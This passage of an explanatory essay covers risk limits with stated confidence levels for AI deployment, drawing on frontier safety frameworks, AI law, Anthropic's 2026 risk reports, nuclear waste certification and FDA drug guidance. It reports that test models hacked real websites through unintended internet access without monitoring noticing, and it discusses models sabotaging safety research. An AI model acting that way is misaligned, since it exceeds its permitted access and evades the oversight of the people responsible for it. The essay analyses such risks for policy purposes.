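# Quantitative risk tolerances with stated confidence levels for AI deployment

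## What "risk below x with confidence y" means

A quantitative risk tolerance is the highest probability of a defined harm at which a deployment may go ahead. Engineers and regulators have long used such limits in industries where accidents kill people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year.

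A limit alone does not settle how sure anyone must be that a system meets it. Nobody can observe a system's true failure rate directly. People infer it from tests and past use, and the inference can be wrong. A fuller criterion therefore has two numbers, as in this sentence about a chatbot:

> Fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of this kind produce usable harmful help, with 95% confidence.

The *harm* is "usable harmful help", which somebody has to define precisely enough that two graders would agree on whether an answer counts. The *unit of exposure*, over which the risk is counted, is a request of a certain kind. The *limit*, written x, is 1 in 10,000, and the *confidence level*, written y, is 95%. The 95% has no meaning without the *evidence*, which the sentence omits, because a different set of tests would justify a different figure.

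The unit usually gets too little attention, though it determines how strict a limit is. If a service handles a million such requests a day, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per request allows almost 100 harmful answers daily. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year of operation would be extremely strict. Reliability engineers use both kinds of unit. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) point out in *Confidence* that IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of computer-based systems, has one scale for failures per demand and another for failures per hour.

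### Two layers of uncertainty

The sentence about the chatbot contains two uncertainties that are easy to confuse: whether the next request will go wrong, and how often requests go wrong in general.

The nuclear risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981) set out the standard way to distinguish them in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They argued that people had long disagreed about the meaning of "probability" because two camps used the word for different ideas, so they gave each idea its own name. A *frequency* is the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and can in principle be measured. A *probability* is a number that expresses somebody's state of knowledge. For example, if a coin is about to be tossed 10,000 times, a person who is unsure whether it is fair cannot predict the fraction of heads with one number, but can draw a curve showing how plausible each fraction is.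 Kaplan and Garrick call this a "probability of frequency".

Let p be the fraction of requests to the chatbot that would produce the harm over a very long run of real use. Even someone who knew p exactly could not predict which request would fail next. This uncertainty comes from chance and is called aleatory uncertainty. Uncertainty about the value of p itself is called epistemic uncertainty. More testing reduces epistemic uncertainty but does not change p.

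A program that always fails on the same inputs still has a probability of failure, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs those are or when users will supply them. Some software experts used to dispute this, but the reasoning eventually prevailed, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). (Language models add some randomness, since they usually choose their words partly by chance.) The value of p therefore depends on both the system and its *operational profile*, the mix of inputs and conditions in real use. A new group of users can raise p even if the model doesn't change.

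A frequency is easy to picture for requests, which come in millions, but harder to picture for a harm that might happen once or never, such as a model's release leading to a catastrophe. For such cases, Kaplan and Garrick use a thought experiment in which people take the same course of action many times and count how often the harm follows. Here p is the number of occurrences per trial, and since nobody can run the trials, nearly all the uncertainty is ignorance. Kaplan and Garrick considered probability indispensable in this situation. They seem right that it is the language to use, but using it does not make the resulting number a good estimate.

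### The statement in symbols

With p for the true frequency, the whole criterion is

P(p ≤ x) ≥ y

or in words: the probability that the true risk is no higher than the limit must be at least y. The small p is a fact about the world. The capital P measures the assessor's uncertainty about that fact, given the evidence. (Bishop and colleagues use the letters the other way round, with y for the limit.) If one draws the assessor's curve over all possible values of p, the criterion requires at least a fraction y of the area under it to lie at or to the left of x.

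A system can fail this criterion for two quite different reasons. The risk may well be too high, or the assessor may simply know too little. Bloomfield and colleagues have a calculation that shows the second. They take several assessors who all think the most likely failure rate of a system is 0.003, and who differ only in how widely they spread their doubt. Let the limit be 1 in 100. The least certain assessor has only about 67% confidence that the system meets it. For a more certain assessor, whose average over all the possible values is 0.004, the same formula gives about 99%. With y set at 95%, one of them would approve the system and the other would not, although their best guesses are identical. (Whether a rule should look at this kind of percentile or at the average is a separate choice, which belongs with the choice of y.)

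The criterion also covers only part of a risk. Kaplan and Garrick describe a risk as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the frequency of damage at least that large. Uncertainty turns this into a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. A risk tolerance uses only one point, comparing x with the frequency that the 95% curve gives for a chosen level of damage. Two systems can match at that point and differ enormously at higher levels of damage. A developer who worries about both minor and catastrophic harms therefore needs a separate limit for each.

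### Two readings of the confidence level

So far y has been the probability that an assessor, after seeing the evidence, assigns to p being below x. This is the Bayesian reading, and y is then a *posterior confidence*. Statisticians more often use "confidence" in the frequentist sense, to mean the long-run success rate of a method.

On the frequentist reading, p is a fixed number with no probability attached to it, and only the test data vary. A method uses the data to calculate an *upper confidence bound*, U. It is a 95% method if U is at or above the true p in at least 95% of repeated uses, whatever the value of p. The assessor approves the system if U is no higher than x. This guarantees that a system whose p is above x will be approved at most 5% of the time, because approval would require U to be below p.

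Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, stress that a confidence guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any one result. Jerzy Neyman, who laid the foundations of the theory, said the answer was "obviously in the negative" to the question of whether, once the data are in, the true value has the stated probability of lying in a particular interval.

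Suppose a developer tests each new model on 4,602 requests and approves it only if none of them produces the harm. A model whose true rate is just above 1 in 1,000 passes with probability 0.999^4602, or about 1%. A pass therefore supports "below 1 in 1,000, with 99% confidence" in the frequentist sense. Bishop and colleagues give these figures on the conditions that the grader catches every failure and the test requests represent real use.

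Suppose that of every 100 models this developer trains, 99 have a rate just above 1 in 1,000 and one has a rate close to zero. About one of the 99 bad models will pass by luck, and the good one will pass too. About half the models that pass are therefore over the limit, so an assessor who knows the mix should have a posterior confidence of around 50% that a passing model is below it. If the mix were 99 good models to one bad, the same pass would justify a posterior confidence of about 99.99%. The frequentist figure is 99% in both cases, because it describes how often the test catches a bad model, which doesn't depend on the mix.

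*Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* also argues, using a different case, that a reliable outside fact can affect what one should believe about a quantity without changing the method's long-run behaviour.

The two figures sometimes coincide. An assessor who started by considering every value of p from 0 to 1 equally plausible would have a posterior confidence of 99% after 4,602 clean requests. But this depends on the starting assumption, which few people would defend for a model that has already gone through safety training.

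Confusion between the readings is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found misreadings of confidence intervals in every population studied, including people with long experience. If a deployment rule uses "95% confidence" without defining it, some readers will probably take it to mean a 95% chance that the particular system is safe enough.

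A frequentist rule can be applied without any prior opinion about the system, so an outsider can check it, and it caps how often systems with risk above x are approved. But it does not establish what share of approved systems exceed x, which is arguably what the public cares about, and it is of little use where there are no repeated trials. Posterior confidence addresses the decision-maker's actual question and can combine test results with other kinds of evidence, but it depends on who is judging and what they know. Kaplan and Garrick accept this dependence. They give the example of a man about to reach into his mailbox, who sees no danger because he does not know that someone has put a rattlesnake in it. They add that two rational people with identical information must reach the same assessment.

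Assessors may disagree about the same system's risk. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge the failure probability of one safety-critical system. Three put it very high, while the main group was about 90% confident that it was below 1 in 100. The sample was small, but the disagreement was wide enough that approval could depend on whose judgment was used.

### Where the term "chance constraint" comes from

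P(p ≤ x) ≥ y is a *chance constraint*, a requirement that some condition hold with at least a given probability. The term comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning, and specifically from *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959). The problem behind it concerned heating oil and was the subject of an earlier paper, *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958).

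Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) later described, in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, how Standard Oil of New Jersey had to schedule the production, storage and distribution of heating oil when demand depended on the weather. The first model treated the weather as an opponent choosing the worst possible moves, but this "clairvoyant malevolence" did not seem a fair description of weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some conceivable cold spells would have pushed demand beyond what it could supply, and it had fallen short several times. The planners needed a way to write down a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

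The heating-oil constraint has the same form as the risk tolerance P(p ≤ x) ≥ y, but its probability described variation in the weather. In the risk tolerance, p already accounts for chance events, and the outer probability describes the assessor's uncertainty about p.

Planners can impose chance constraints individually or jointly on a set of conditions, and the joint version is harder to satisfy. The same distinction applies to AI deployment. If a developer shows with 95% posterior confidence that each of five harms is below its limit, and the uncertainties are independent, the confidence that all five are below their limits is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

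### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

AI developers and regulators mostly use other kinds of threshold, so the word alone is ambiguous. Koessler and colleagues distinguish the kinds by what they measure. A *risk threshold*, such as x, is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards become necessary, such as the ability to give working instructions for obtaining a biological weapon. A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation used in training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise.

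Capability and compute are both proxies for risk, and compute is the less direct one. A model's ability to help with a weapon becomes a risk only when combined with other factors, such as how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models still most often define acceptable risk through capability thresholds.

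*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents capability thresholds as the workable compromise. Developers can test what a model can do, but to estimate risk they also need figures for attackers, defences and circumstances on which there is little historical data. Compute is even easier to measure than capability, but it is a weaker indicator of danger.

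Risk limits and capability thresholds can work together. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a *risk model*, a description of the steps from an AI system to a harm, to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Companies would set the capability threshold at that level and rely mainly on it for day-to-day decisions. Until risk estimates improve, the risk limit would inform decisions but not dictate them. Stating the limit also lets others check whether the capability threshold is set at the right level.

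## What AI companies and laws now commit to

Developers of the most advanced AI models publish policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that describe when they will add safeguards or hold a model back. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to these documents. Most of the frameworks and laws describe the harm they aim to prevent, and some include casualty figures. They describe the acceptable probability of that harm only with words such as "significantly" or "material", and none of those covered here sets a confidence level.

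### Company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, its fifth version in under five months. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it gives a more definite measure, an event with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

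The policy has no numerical limit on the probability of such harms. For weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. If the chance of a catastrophic biological attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000 without the model, one reader might call a rise to 1.1 in 1,000 significant, while another might accept a doubling. It also matters whether the increase is measured as a ratio or a difference, because doubling a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 adds far less expected harm than doubling a chance of 1 in 100.

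The numbers in Anthropic's policy measure capability. The policy treats AI research as automated if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also treats research as automated if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9, so a year at double the pace would bring a factor of 81. Two people could check such thresholds against the same data, at least roughly, but the thresholds do not specify the probability of a catastrophe once a model crosses them.

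Anthropic says it avoids more specific rules because the field changes too fast to predict which tests or safeguards will be needed. It concedes that developers may therefore have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

The policy's commitments have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic makes no unconditional promise to follow the recommendations. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticized the company for abandoning unilateral commitments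 to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Under the new approach, the acceptable level of risk can depend on what competitors do, so the policy does not set a fixed x, even in words.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was more exact about severity, counting a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm before OpenAI deployed a highly capable model, but did not quantify "sufficiently". Google DeepMind and Meta relied on capability levels and threat scenarios. Meta, for instance, committed to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable an attack capable of leading to catastrophe.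 The table compares the frameworks on the elements of a full risk tolerance. All versions except Anthropic's are from 2025, and later revisions may differ.

| Framework | Severity | Probability of harm | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | In words, with COVID-19 as a yardstick for novel weapons | No number | None; "strong argument" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No number | None |
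| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | In words | No number | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | In words, through threat scenarios | No number | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not part of the numerical limits | No number; limits on test results instead | None |

xAI came closest to a numerical deployment rule. Its August 2025 framework required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous help. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

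An outsider with the same test could check these limits, but they limit how often a model gives certain responses, not how much harm results. Estimating risk from an answer rate would also require knowing how many people make such requests, how often an answer is good enough to use, and how often a user with a good answer goes on to hurt anyone. A model that answered 1 in 20 restricted queries could be nearly harmless if the answers were useless, or very dangerous if a few were excellent. The limit on dishonesty also seems loose, since a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and pass.

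Without a confidence level, the size of the test doesn't affect whether a model passes either. A model that answers 4 of 100 restricted queries passes because its observed rate is 4%. But the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate, for queries drawn in the same way, is about 9%, nearly twice the limit.

AI companies generally do not set numerical risk tolerances. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, either quantitative or qualitative. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The grades involve judgment, cover only what companies wrote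 down, which may differ from what they do, and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not all due to unachievable criteria.

### What the law requires

Developers can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires *acceptance criteria* for each systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. A developer normally divides each risk into measurable tiers, defined by the model's capabilities and, optionally, by estimates of risk. It must explain why its use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and it may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but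 a verbal rating such as "unlikely" can be enough.

The Code also requires a *safety margin*, a gap between the estimated risk and the limit that must allow for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment and the effectiveness of safeguards. This is the closest these texts come to a confidence level, but the Code does not fix the margin's size, and a margin alone would not determine how sure the developer is that the risk is below the limit. In the calculation by Bloomfield and colleagues, the assessors had the same best guess, and so the same margin, but differed widely in their confidence that the system met the limit.

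California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

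SB 53 therefore sets a threshold for damage but not for probability. Most people would probably consider a 1-in-100 chance of 60 deaths "material", but it is much less clear whether a 1-in-a-million chance would qualify, or whether a smaller probability should count when 60 million people could die. The act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not ban deployment above a given level of risk. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If a company has promised only to keep risk "acceptable", it is hard to show that it has broken that promise.

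Companies can also keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main policy. Anthropic leaves SB 53's definitions to separate compliance documents. Calvin complains that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on models used only inside the company.

New York's legislature initially went further. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with agreed amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

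A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 uses a similar severity floor of 50 casualties or $1 billion. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Calvin called this an enormously high bar, in criticism that Mowshowitz quotes.

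The draft would also reverse the burden of proof found in a risk tolerance. The rule P(p ≤ x) ≥ y requires a developer to show that its model's risk is low, so a developer that knows little about the risk has to wait. The draft would instead require the government to show that the risk is high before blocking a model, so a government that knows little would have to let it go ahead. The two rules could agree on clearly safe and clearly dangerous models but give opposite answers for every model in between, where most of the hard cases may be.

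### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company assesses its own risk in detail but without numerical limits. One of the report's main subjects is misalignment in high-stakes settings, which is the danger that a model with wide access inside an organization uses that access to cause lasting harm, for instance by sabotaging safety research.

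The argument begins like a calculation. Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment that arises naturally in training into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. As the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out, it then breaks each part into three factors:

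risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

But most of the values in the formula are given in words rather than numbers. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely", and that the company is "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm if it exists. It seems fair to read the first phrase as 1 in 100 and the second as meaning that 40% of the harm gets through, which gives a product of 0.4%. It also seems fair to read them as 1 in 10,000 and 20%, which gives a product 200 times smaller.

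Anthropic's overall risk ratings have risen. In a February 2026 report, it called the risk "very low but not negligible", and in an April report, it called the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised its rating for misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason to doubt that its monitoring would catch something worse.

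Anthropic chose "low" for the new rating because it had become less certain, though it held that its arguments probably still supported "very low". If it had reported one number for the risk and another for its confidence, it could have kept the first and lowered the second. On a single verbal scale, it could express growing doubt only by raising the risk. That can be reasonable if the rating stands for the average of all the values the risk might have, since more weight on bad possibilities should raise the average. But a reader who sees only "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks the danger has grown or thinks it knows less about it.

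Mowshowitz was inclined to call the risk "medium" and noted that the levels seem to have no strict definition. This makes the disagreement hard to settle, because he and Anthropic might assign quite different probabilities to a catastrophe, or assign similar ones and use the words differently.

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

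Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version.

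Jurkovic and colleagues thought it more likely than not that p was below whatever limit "low" implies, but they did not think the report justified a high confidence level y. A decision-maker who needs only a best guess can read their review as approval, but one who needs 99% confidence should read it as a refusal. Anthropic's policy does not specify which level of confidence a "strong argument" requires.

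Their doubt about detection matters because a reassuring result is weak evidence if the method would often give the same result for a high-risk model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor begins 80% confident that a model's risk is low. The review process reports "low" for 95% of low-risk models and 60% of high-risk ones. After a "low" result, the assessor should be about 86% confident. If the process reported "low" for only 5% of high-risk models, the assessor should be nearly 99% confident.

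A safety argument based on limited capability also stops working as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that such arguments may at first rely heavily on what models cannot do, but will probably need evidence about monitoring, restrictions and the models' own tendencies as the risk becomes harder to rule out. The October review found that this additional evidence was weaker than the evidence of limited capability.

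METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was "very low". METR agreed with the rating but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A low estimate can therefore be reasonable even when the argument offered for it is poor, but readers then need to find other evidence for it.

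METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. This disagreement was easier to follow than the one over misalignment because the threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is at least a defined quantity.

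### Whether companies should state a number

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits for now to inform capability thresholds but not to decide releases, mainly because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. The METR reviews give some support to this view. If specialists with access to internal documents cannot confidently confirm a rating as broad as "low", they probably cannot confirm that an annual probability is below 1 in 10,000.

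*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025), which supplied the standard for Stelling and colleagues' grades, argues for stronger numerical commitments. It proposes that each developer state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. A company that sets no explicit tolerance still has an implicit one, because its choice of safeguards leaves some risk in place, but outsiders cannot easily examine or challenge that tolerance. An explicit tolerance also lets outsiders see when a company relaxes its standards.

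In their scheme, the developer turns the tolerance into pairs of measurable conditions. A *key risk indicator* measures how dangerous the model is, and a *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. For example, the risk indicator might be the share of novices who can complete a hazardous laboratory plan with the model's help, and the control indicator might be the share of attempted bypasses that the safeguards block. If the risk indicator rises above a set level, the control indicator must reach its own set level, and the developer pauses if it cannot. A risk model has to show why meeting both conditions would keep the remaining risk below the tolerance, with a margin for surprises.

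Both proposals would have developers state a limit and use a risk model to derive practical thresholds from it. They differ mainly in how much authority the limit should have while estimates are poor. The argument about visibility seems stronger because it doesn't depend on accurate estimates. When Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low", it had published no limit to compare the change with. A stated limit would have obliged the company to explain whether the new level was still acceptable, even if the estimate was rough.

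A company that sets its own risk limit can still choose a convenient one. Koessler and colleagues argue that it is ultimately more appropriate for regulators to set the limit.

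## Regulations that already state both a limit and a confidence level

Regulators in several other industries have put both a limit and a confidence level into their rules. Similar confidence levels can mean different things, because some describe uncertainty about the hazard itself, while others cover only the statistical error in a set of computer simulations.

### The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

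The US Department of Energy buries waste from nuclear weapons production at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a mine in a salt bed about 650 meters below southeastern New Mexico. The waste is mostly items such as rags, tools and protective gear contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. The salt creeps slowly and should eventually close around it. Before the first shipment could arrive, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to certify that the site would meet the agency's containment limits for 10,000 years.

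The harm is a *cumulative release*, the total radioactivity that reaches the surface or crosses the site's underground boundary over that period. The EPA adjusts for how dangerous each substance is and for the amount of waste buried, so that the release limit always equals 1 "EPA unit". For the substances that matter most at WIPP, one unit is about 1/10,000 of the long-lived radioactivity in the repository. EPA's *CARD 34 Results of Performance Assessments*, the agency's review of the original application, gives two limits:

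- The chance of a release above 1 unit must be less than 1 in 10.
- The chance of a release above 10 units must be less than 1 in 1,000.

The unit of exposure is one repository over 10,000 years. Nobody can test that, so the Department of Energy simulated it. The main danger was that people in the distant future, unaware of the waste, would drill into it. The simulation had four steps:

1. Pick a value for each of 57 uncertain physical properties, such as how easily fluid passes through the rock.
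2. Calculate how brine and gas would behave in a repository with those properties.
3. Generate 10,000 possible futures, each with its own random sequence of boreholes. The variables include when each hole is drilled, which waste it hits and whether it reaches pressurized brine below.
4. Add up the release in each future, and plot the share of futures that exceed each size of release.

This produces one curve. The Department repeated the process with 300 sets of physical properties, in three groups of 100. Each curve shows the spread of futures due to chance, and the curves differ from one another because of ignorance about the site. The result is a large working example of Kaplan and Garrick's "probability of frequency".

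The rule uses the figure of 95% twice. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Results of performance assessments* (2006), first requires enough curves that the highest one exceeds the 99th percentile of all possible curves "with at least a 0.95 probability". The purpose is to make sure that the sample includes some very unfavorable sets of properties. A randomly chosen curve has a 0.99 chance of falling below the 99th percentile, so n independent curves all fall below it with probability 0.99^n. The requirement is therefore

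1 − 0.99^n ≥ 0.95

which gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.07. The EPA's review gives the answer as 298, but strictly it is 299, because 298 curves give a probability of 94.996%. The Department had run 300, so the slip made no difference. Its curves were not quite independent either, because the software spread its choices evenly over the range of each property. The EPA accepted the formula anyway, since even spreading covers the range better than independent draws do.

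The second use of 95% is in the test that the site must pass. The Department must show "at least a 95 percent level of statistical confidence" that the mean of all possible curves meets both limits. The Department averaged the curves in each group of 100, then used the spread among the three averages to calculate an upper confidence bound on the overall mean.

This 95% covers the sampling error from running only 300 simulations. It doesn't cover errors in the models or in the probabilities assigned to each physical property. The rule therefore differs from P(p ≤ x) ≥ 95%. Suppose 20 of the 300 curves gave a 90% chance of exceeding 1 unit and the other 280 gave almost none. The mean would be 6%, and the site would pass if the three groups agreed closely. But nearly 7% of the curves would be far above the limit, so the site would fail a test that required 95% of them to be below it.

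WIPP would have passed either test. None of the 300 curves showed a release above 10 units in 10,000 futures. Only two showed more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of exceeding 1 unit, and the higher of those chances was 2 in 10,000, well below the limit of 1 in 10.

That looks like a 500-fold margin, but the margin in the size of the release was much smaller. EPA also lists the highest curve's value at smaller releases: a 7.8% chance of exceeding 0.2 units, and a 61% chance of exceeding 0.1. If the models had understated every release by a factor of ten, the highest curve would have shown a 61% chance of breaking a limit that allows 10%. (The mean curve, which the rule judges, was lower.)

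EPA staff reviewed about 1,600 input values, questioned 58 of them and remained concerned about 24. The agency then made the Department rerun all 300 simulations with the EPA's own choices for those 24 and corrected computer code. The calculated releases rose slightly but stayed below a tenth of the limits. The EPA certified the site in May 1998, and the first waste arrived in March 1999.

The Department has to apply for recertification every five years. According to EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2017), the Department's 2014 calculation put the release with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded at 0.261 units, with a 95% upper bound of 0.384. The EPA asked for a rerun with several changes, including more soluble plutonium and a greater chance of drilling into pressurized brine. The estimate rose to 0.541 units, which was still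 far below the limit of 10 but well above the earlier upper bound. That bound covered only sampling error under the original inputs, so it did not account for changes to them.

### The 2014 release

On February 14, 2014, while workers were still filling the mine at WIPP, a drum of waste burst underground and released radioactive material. A truck had caught fire underground nine days earlier. A technical team traced the release to a single drum whose contents were chemically incompatible, and reported that it had contaminated 21 people with low-level radioactivity (summarized in Department of Energy, 2015). Some of the material bypassed the filters through leaks in the ventilation system, and instruments found traces off-site. Accident investigators blamed weaknesses in the ventilation and a decline in safety management and culture, according to a Department of Energy (2019) presentation.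 Workers placed no more waste in the mine for nearly three years after the release.

The certified calculation had given no probability for an accident of this kind. Kirkes and Patterson (2015) explain in *WIPP* that the assessment begins when the repository is sealed and runs for 10,000 years. It includes present-day operations only if they affect the repository's later condition. The calculation therefore covered future drilling and mining, gas pressure, and the movement of brine and groundwater. It did not cover fires, reacting drums, faulty ventilation or harm to workers during the decades of filling. Other rules governed those risks.

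Kirkes, who worked for a contractor, and Patterson, who worked for the Department of Energy, argued that the release cast no doubt on the long-term predictions. The EPA also treated the release separately from those predictions and recertified the site in 2017. This seems mostly right, because an accident before closure cannot contradict a forecast about the period after closure. But the forecast relies on records of what the drums contain, and a drum with prohibited contents had reached the mine, which is at least weak evidence that those records are unreliable.

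The filling stage, which the calculation leaves out, is also getting longer. The original application assumed that the site would close in about 2033. Nuclear News' *DOE plans to expand WIPP’s capacity and operational life* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Department committed to operating it until about 2083. Filling is now planned to last about 84 years instead of about 34. The EPA had already approved two replacement disposal areas in July 2025, mainly to restore capacity lost through the accident, after finding that the site would still meet the EPA release limits.

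A rule for AI could leave a similar gap if it limited the risk from a model only after public release, because it would not cover the earlier months when the developer uses the model internally.

### The FDA's guidance on diabetes drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a different problem because it could observe the harm directly but had too few cases to judge. Companies had tested drugs for type 2 diabetes mainly for whether they lowered blood sugar. In 2007 an analysis that pooled many trials linked one such drug, rosiglitazone, to heart attacks. The estimated odds were 1.43 times those in the comparison group, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.98 (Turner, 2020, *FDA’s New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*), so the drug could have raised the odds trivially or nearly doubled them.

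In December 2008 the FDA issued guidance for all new drugs of this type. Formally it was a set of recommendations, but the agency applied it to every such drug, whether or not there was any sign of heart trouble. The quantity was the rate of serious cardiovascular events (mainly heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease) among patients taking the drug, divided by the rate in a comparison group. The full guidance is in the background paper that the FDA (2018) prepared for a later meeting. It had two stages:

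- Before approval, the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for this ratio had to be below 1.8.
- If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to bring it below 1.3.

The confidence level is frequentist and describes the trial method. Half of the 5% error in a two-sided interval lies above the upper end, so that end is a 97.5% upper confidence bound. A drug that truly raised the risk by 80% would pass the first stage at most about 2.5% of the time. The FDA also said that a best estimate of 1.5 for the ratio would not be reassuring, even if the upper end were below 1.8.

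#### Why two stages suit sparse data

The width of the interval depends on the number of events, not directly on the number of patients. If the two groups are the same size and the drug has little effect, then approximately

upper end = observed ratio × e^(3.92/√d)

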